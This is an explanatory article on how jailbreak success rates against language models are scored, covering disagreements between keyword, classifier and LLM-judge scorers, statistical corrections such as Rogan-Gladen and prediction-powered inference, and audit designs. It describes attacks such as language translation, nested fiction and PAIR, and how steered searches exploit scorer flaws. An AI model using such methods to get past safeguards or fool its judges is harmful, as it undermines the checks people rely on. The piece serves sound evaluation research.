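The human labels in this study also depend on a definition. For requests about weapons or hacking, a reply counted if it offered steps toward the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, a reply had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. One person wrote this standard after a pilot and applied it alone. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible if they can't check it. They treat the labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth.

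People can agree that a reply is harmful while disagreeing about why. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* asks annotators to rate whether a reply treats a harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives material help in carrying it out. For most kinds of harm, the highest rating on either aspect makes the reply a violation. When nine people rated the same 40 replies, their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for help. The benchmark's developers also failed to reproduce some published success rates, partly, they say, because papers define success differently. Some papers count any reply without an explicit refusal as a success, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require that the reply fulfill the harmful purpose.

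The requests can also create a gap between compliance and harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions about using adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A scorer that detected compliance perfectly would still report harm when a model answered a harmless request.

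### One attack at 96% and at 2.7%

Scorers disagreed most in the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests. The three scorers were a keyword check for refusals, a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions.

| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
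| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first under two methods and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 replies chosen for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model responded as if translation were the task. The keyword check correctly found no refusal in these replies, but not refusing was a poor definition of success.

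The cause of the disagreement is less clear for the fictional scenarios, where the classifier accepted none of the 150 replies and Qwen3-30B accepted 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so either scorer could be wrong, or only one of them could be counting harmful content in a story. The methods also chose among multiple replies in different ways, which affects the results for the other attacks in the table.

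An attack does not always gain a visible advantage when the model that guides it also grades it. Qwen3-30B did both for PAIR, yet PAIR ranked sixth of the eight attacks under Qwen3-30B and second under the classifier. If sharing a judge had strongly inflated PAIR's scores, PAIR would probably have ranked higher under Qwen3-30B than under the classifier. The search was short, with at most nine replies per request, so PAIR had few chances to find replies that Qwen3-30B misgraded.

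The number of attempts could reverse a ranking even when the scorer stayed the same. With Qwen3-30B as the scorer, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate on Vicuna, and the fictional scenarios had 32%. The researchers then cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and allowed the fictional scenarios five replies instead of one. The rewriting attack's rate fell to 16%, and the fictional scenarios' rate rose to 66%.

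### What published studies use

In many studies, the researchers' choice of scorer determines what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, selected from 433 search results at major conferences and in two research libraries. ASR was a metric in 66 of them. Classifiers appeared in 39, language-model judges in 35, checks for refusal phrases in 14 and human annotation in 13. Some papers used several methods.

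Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 borrowed one from earlier work, 18 relied on an existing model's definition, and 23 gave none. Some papers belong to more than one group. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) describes the consequence for automated testing tools, which rarely have agreed labels and use the scorer's outputs instead.

The review doesn't establish how common circular scoring is, because Wan and colleagues recorded which scorer each paper used but not whether the attack had also optimized against it. Their search ended in June 2025 and left out preprints and industry reports, so the counts don't describe the newest work. Still, if only 13 of 76 papers used human annotation, most had no human labels of their own to detect a scorer's mistakes.

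### Why a good scorer can have poor precision

Scorers do much better on some tests than these disagreements suggest. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six scorers on two existing sets of human-labeled replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from five attacks, including refusals, and JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from eight attacks, with refusals excluded. Five of the scorers need a language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their methods.

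The best scorer was JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions and rates how well the reply answers each. It was right on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The same developers made JADES and JailbreakQR and may have built the same idea of success into both, but JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which the developers of a competing scorer made.

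High accuracy was again misleading in some cases. The JailbreakBench judge was right on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but a scorer that marked every attack as failed would have been right on 78%. Of the 85 successes the judge reported, 30 were false, a precision of 64.7%.

StrongREJECT gives the most useful comparison with the near-chance results of Schwinn and colleagues' audit, where its precision was 22%. Mu's published scores imply that it accepted 80 of the JailMeter-Eva replies, 65 of them correctly, for a precision of 81%. The gap seems to suggest that one study used a much worse version of the scorer or tested it against an attack optimized to fool it.

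A scorer's precision falls when harmful outputs are rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. In Mu's test, 73 of the 330 replies were successes. StrongREJECT caught 89% of them and wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. With the same error rates, its precision would be only 22% if 1.8% of outputs were harmful, and repeated attempts on well-trained models can easily produce a share that low. JADES would do little better. If 1% of outputs were harmful, about four in five of the replies it accepted would be false positives.

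This calculation shows only that rarity could explain the whole difference. Mu used StrongREJECT's written rubric with a newer language model, and the error rates might change on other replies. Refusals are usually easier for a scorer to reject than the replies in JailMeter-Eva, so the false-positive rate would probably be lower on a full set of outputs. Harmful replies would then have to be even rarer to produce a precision of 22%.

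Sampling also explains part of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues sampled only replies that StrongREJECT had accepted, while Wan and colleagues kept every reply, including the 918 that no scorer accepted. The definition of harm is less likely to explain the audit's low precision, because its labelers used a standard that favored the attacker.

Search pressure also differed between the studies. The attacks in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts, and some used a judge's feedback. Wan and colleagues' GCG attack used no harm scorer. Mu's data fall somewhere between, since they include PAIR, which normally uses its own judge. Because the share of harmful replies and the labeling rules also differed, comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of search pressure.

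### Harm that scorers miss

Scorers can also make an attack look less successful than it was. In *AgentRedBench*, GPT-5.4 regraded all 178 attempts, including those that the original judge, Haiku, had called failures. It moved 11 from harmless to harmful and three the other way, which raised the number of harmful attempts from 92 to 100. But all 11 additions were partial successes, and the number of full successes fell from 65 to 62. Whether Haiku overstated or understated the harm depends on whether partial successes count.

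Better evidence comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organization FAR.AI. The attacks combined known techniques in fixed ways and did not adapt to the target's replies. GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and coverage of the harmful content expected in a full answer, and a reply counted as harmful only if it passed all three tests. This makes false positives less likely, but a harmful reply that narrowly fails one test counts as harmless.

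Members of the organization's red team labeled 600 replies. The scorer wrongly accepted 8 of the 354 harmless ones (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 harmful ones (23.6%). Misses were most common in biology, at 33%, and least common in cybersecurity, at 11%.

These rates partly reflect a second round of labeling. The scorer initially had 10 false positives and 74 misses. Labelers then reread those 84 replies without seeing the earlier verdicts, and 18 labels changed to match the scorer's. They did not reread replies on which the scorer and the first labeler had agreed, so the second round could only raise the scorer's measured accuracy. After relabeling, the scorer still missed nearly a quarter of the harmful replies.

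The real shortfall may be larger, because Timm and colleagues sampled about as many accepted replies as rejected ones for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People judged 97% of the accepted replies and 28% of the rejected ones harmful. If the scorer accepted 20% of all attempts and those percentages held, the reported success rate would be 20% and the true rate about 42%. The scorer would then have missed more than half of the harmful replies, rather than 23.6%.

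On better-defended models, the same scorer erred slightly in the other direction. In a random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, it accepted two and people accepted none. Neither the scorer nor people accepted any of 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7. Because neither sample contained harmful replies, the scorer's only possible errors were false positives.

False positives matter less on the leaderboard than in a search that stops at its first accepted reply, because the leaderboard calls a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. At the measured error rates, a technique that never worked would score about 2%, while one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fail to qualify. Random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these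 counts are more likely too low than too high. A technique could still qualify wrongly if it drew the same misleading kind of reply on most requests, because the scorer could then repeat one mistake often enough to pass the threshold.

A scorer's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it will overestimate or underestimate the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both comply with half of all harmful requests. A judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but its mix of misses and false positives differs between them. It reports an average success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. To predict such a difference, researchers need to measure the judge's miss rate and false positive rate on replies from each combination of model and attack.

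## Estimating real success after a steered search

To correct the success rate of a steered attack, researchers need people to label some of its outputs. The simplest correction, which Schwinn and colleagues used, multiplies the reported success rate by the scorer's precision. If a scorer reports success on 60% of behaviors and its precision is 0.3, the corrected rate is 18%.

This works when each behavior has one accepted output. If the search continues after the first acceptance, a behavior may have several, and one harmful output among them is enough for a real success. Limbach and colleagues therefore estimate

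$$\text{corrected ASR} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[1-(1-p)^{K_b}\right]$$

where $B$ is the number of behaviors, $K_b$ is the number of accepted outputs for behavior $b$, and $p$ is the precision. The term $(1-p)^{K_b}$ is the chance that all of a behavior's accepted outputs are false alarms.

With $p = 0.3$, a behavior with one accepted output has a 0.30 chance of being a real success, and a behavior with five has a $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$ chance. Suppose an attack on 100 behaviors gets no accepted output for 40 of them, one for 30 and five for the other 30. The success rate is 60% according to the scorer, 18% with the simple correction and 34% with the formula.

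### How the corrected rate can be wrong

The formula assumes that the scorer's errors on different outputs are independent. A steered attack tends to reuse a flaw it has found in the scorer, so the five outputs may be all real or all false. The chance of a real success then stays at 0.30 however many outputs the scorer accepts, and the estimate for the 100 behaviors drops back to 18%. With milder clustering, the chance falls in between. If precision is 0.6 for half of the behaviors and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one real success among five accepted outputs is 0.49. As long as average precision doesn't depend on how many outputs a behavior has, the true rate lies between the two corrections, so a careful study would report both.

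Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates when they estimate what it costs to find a jailbreak. They measure how many techniques two successful attacks share. Under their formula, five equally weighted attacks that overlap by half count as 1.7 distinct attacks, and five identical attacks count as one. Someone could count accepted outputs the same way, but attacks that use different techniques may still produce replies that the scorer wrongly accepts for the same reason.

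Pooling precision across attacks also biases the estimates. Suppose a scorer's precision is 0.9 on attack A and 0.1 on attack B, and an audit takes half its sample from each. The pooled precision is 0.5. If the reported success rates are 40% for A and 80% for B, correcting with the pooled precision gives 20% and 40%, so B looks twice as strong. Correcting with separate precisions gives 36% and 8%. Precision differs by nearly as much in real audits. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), people confirmed 94.2% of the outputs that a panel of three judges had accepted. Applying that precision to the Inpainting attack on the circuit-breaker model would have lowered the reported success rate from 36.7% to only 35%, but the rate based on human labels was 11.7%.

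The size of the audit also limits the precision of the estimate. If people confirm 30 of 100 accepted outputs, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for a proportion) runs from 22% to 40%. For the 100 behaviors above, this gives a real success rate of 13% to 24% under the simple correction and 28% to 39% under the formula. The two ranges don't overlap, so the assumption about clustering matters more here than sampling error. Auditors can test that assumption only if they label several outputs per behavior.

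The interval is also too narrow if it ignores clustering. If the 100 outputs come from 20 behaviors, five from each, and labels within a behavior have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 33 independent labels. The interval for the precision then widens to 17–47%. Splitting an audit into subgroups also widens the intervals, because each subgroup has fewer labels. Timm and colleagues labeled 600 replies, but only 20 of the biology replies were harmless. The scorer accepted none of these 20, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 16%.

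Limbach and colleagues point out that small audits also bias the formula downwards, because underestimating $p$ lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The bias is minor with 100 labels, where the average estimate for five accepted outputs is 0.82 instead of 0.83, but with ten labels the average drops to 0.76.

Researchers can often avoid the formula by reading each behavior's accepted outputs until they find a harmful one or have read them all. In the example, this would take about 113 labels if errors are independent and 144 if they are completely clustered, compared with 100 for the audit. This method counts successes directly, without any assumption about clustering. It takes much more labeling when an attack produces hundreds of false alarms per behavior, and like every method so far, it misses harmful outputs that the scorer rejected.

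### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for disease screening, that accounts for missed cases as well as false alarms. It takes the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a scorer accepts, $A = hr + (1-h)f$, and solves it for the harmful share $h$:

$$\hat h = \frac{A - f}{r - f}$$

*ATTCK-R* estimates that its judge has a 12% false-positive rate and a 15% miss rate. Correcting for these errors lowers a reported success rate of 40% to 38% and a reported 16% to 5.5%, and it makes any reported rate under 12% negative. The paper's counts, however, imply a false-positive rate of 9.6%, which would lower the reported 16% to 8.5% instead. Because the 9.6% comes from only 157 harmless conversations, its 95% interval is 5.9% to 15.2%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

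Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and derive an interval from the approximate variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) \approx \frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + \frac{(1-h)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{h^2\, r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people have labeled. When harm is rare, the middle term usually dominates, so most of the labels should go to harmless outputs. For the *ATTCK-R* judge and a reported rate of 16%, their approximate rule calls for nearly five times as many harmless labels as harmful ones.

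In simulations with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did. But a correction needs human labels, and those labels alone could also estimate the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected judge.

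Other studies show how the correction can fail. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, only three of the labeled items were missing, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also can't recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing, as in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where the judge flagged none of a batch of customer conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

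*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero and handles clustering with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. The bootstrap resamples whole scientific papers so related comparisons stay together. A red-teaming study could resample whole behaviors for the same reason.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines many automated verdicts with a few human labels without estimating $r$ and $f$ separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan-Gladen correction. People label a random sample of $m$ outputs, and the estimate is the scorer's rate minus its average excess over the human labels:

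$$\hat h_{\mathrm{PPI}} = A - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j - y_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the scorer's verdict on output $j$ and $y_j$ is the human label, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Take an invented attack with 2,000 saved outputs, of which people label a random 200. They find 24 harmful. The scorer accepts 62 of the same 200, including 22 of the 24 harmful ones, so it exceeds the human rate by 19 percentage points. On the remaining 1,800 outputs, it accepts 30%. The estimates are:

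| Method | Estimated share of harmful outputs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 30% | ±2.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 12% | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.5% | ±8.8 points |
| PPI | 11% | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++ | 11.7% | ±4.0 points |

The scorer alone gives the narrowest margin, but its estimate is far off. PPI does better than Rogan-Gladen, as Chen and colleagues prove for large samples in general. It does worse than the human labels alone because this scorer disagrees with people so often. PPI++ solves this by giving the scorer less weight. It starts from the human rate and adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the scorer's rates on the unlabeled and the labeled outputs. It chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, which gives 0.31 here. The 1,800 automated verdicts then improve the estimate about as much as 50 extra human labels would, and verdicts from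 a better scorer would improve it more.

The table gives shares of outputs, but a published ASR is often the share of behaviors with at least one success. To estimate that share with PPI, people would have to label a random sample of behaviors, reading all the saved outputs for each one. Rogan-Gladen likewise needs error rates for the unit that the success rate counts. *Catching One in Five* had recall only for kinds of defects, not for single conversation turns, so it presents its corrected rates as order-of-magnitude illustrations.

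### Why error rates from before the search don't work

Measuring a scorer's error rates once on a benchmark and reusing them for every attack would take less work, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that each correction method requires something to stay the same between the labeled outputs and the outputs under test. Rogan-Gladen requires the scorer's recall and false-positive rate to stay the same. PPI requires the gap between the scorer's and people's judgments to stay the same, and that gap can change merely because harm becomes more or less common. In their simulation, the judge's error rates never changed, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased when the labeled set had a different share of correct answers from the test set.

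A steered search can raise the false-positive rate too. Suppose a scorer had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% before the search. Steering makes 5% of outputs harmful but also raises the false-positive rate to 20%, so the scorer counts 23.5% of outputs as harmful. Rogan-Gladen gives 26% with the old rates, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure, and the correct 5% with the new rates. PPI fails in the same way if people labeled the outputs before the search. If 1% were harmful then, the scorer overcounted by 0.4 points, and subtracting that leaves 23%.

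Lee, Zeng and colleagues also discuss letting the error rates depend on known features of a response, such as its length. That could help with a known weakness. But nobody knows in advance which weakness a search will find, so the labels have to come from the finished attack's outputs.

Even without any optimization, a judge's error rates can differ too much between models for a shared correction to work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and dividing by $r - f$ magnified the mismatch. PPI++ with separate labels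 for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting $r - f$ for each model and weakening the claim when this value is low or differs between models. The same check would make sense for each attack.

### What each study design removes

Only human labels show how many outputs are harmful. The other designs remove or expose one source of error each, and some cost very little:

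| Design | What it removes | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scorer | Errors specific to the scorer that steered the search | One more scoring pass | Both scorers may make the same mistake |
| Scorer from another model family | Errors inherited from a common base model | One more scoring pass, perhaps at commercial prices | Families can share blind spots |
| Fixed query budget, no early stopping | The scorer's control over when the search ends | The full number of queries for every behavior | Longer searches collect more false alarms |
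| Random human audit of accepted and rejected outputs | Reliance on a scorer's verdict | Hundreds of labels per attack and target | Rare missed harm, and disputes over the written standard |
| Control run on harmless requests | Uncertainty about how many successes the search can fake | A second full search | Harmless requests may not trigger the same errors |

A held-out scorer, which HarmBench's rules already require, is mainly useful as a warning of overfitting. A large drop in measured success under that scorer suggests the search overfit to the original classifier, but a small drop doesn't rule this out, because the two scorers could share the same errors.

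Choosing the second scorer from another model family makes shared errors less likely, though a shared origin isn't always a problem. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, and its average error on that model's output was almost the same as on the others'. Checking this requires human labels for outputs from each family.

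A fixed budget can be expensive. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-stopping search needed 161 replies per behavior on average, so giving every behavior 2,100 replies would have cost 13 times as much. In return, researchers can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget from the same data. If people confirm $k$ of a behavior's $m$ saved outputs as harmful, the chance that a random $n$ of them include at least one is

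$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}$$

Limbach and colleagues use this formula with the judge's verdicts in place of human labels. With 5 successes among 512 outputs, it gives a 66% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The calculation suits attacks whose tries don't depend on earlier results. In a search that uses earlier results to choose later tries, the first 100 outputs are not a random sample of the 512.

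For the human audit, researchers can sample accepted and rejected outputs separately and weight the results by how common each group is:

$$\hat h = A\,p + (1-A)\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of rejected outputs that are harmful. Suppose the scorer accepts 5% of outputs with a precision of 0.3. These contribute 1.5 percentage points. If people then read 100 rejected outputs and find no harm, $q$ could still be as high as 3.7%, which would add 3.5 points and more than triple the estimate. On a well-defended model, most of the remaining uncertainty therefore concerns the rejected outputs, and reducing it takes many labels that nearly all say "harmless".

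The labelers shouldn't see the scorer's verdict. The recommender study's labeling form displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels toward that verdict. Timm and colleagues first had all five labelers rate the same ten examples, discussed the disagreements and refined the instructions. A second person then labeled 120 of the 600 replies, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

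Their study also retested promising attacks on new requests. An attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in an area such as chemistry, then on at least 12 of 24 different ones, before a final test on all 72. If 1,500 attacks each worked a quarter of the time, about 170 would pass the first test by luck, but only about one would also pass the second. Retesting takes little extra testing and removes lucky results, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the scorer repeats.

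A control run measures how often a search produces false successes. The attack keeps the same scorer and budget but sends the target model harmless requests, while the scorer still checks for the original harmful behaviors. Nearly every acceptance is then a false positive, although people should check for the occasional harmful reply. Suppose the scorer accepts something for 12% of behaviors in the control run and for 40% in the real attack. If false positives are equally likely in both runs and the scorer misses nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the true success rate is $(0.40 - 0.12)/(1 - 0.12)$, or 32%.

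False alarms may be less likely in the control run, however, because a request for a bread recipe rarely leads to a refusal that mentions bombs. Scoring such refusals as successes was among the most common errors in earlier audits. The control run would miss these errors and make the scorer look more accurate than it is. A second control could cover them by replacing the target model with a program that always refuses and names what it is refusing, so that any success the scorer reports is a false alarm.
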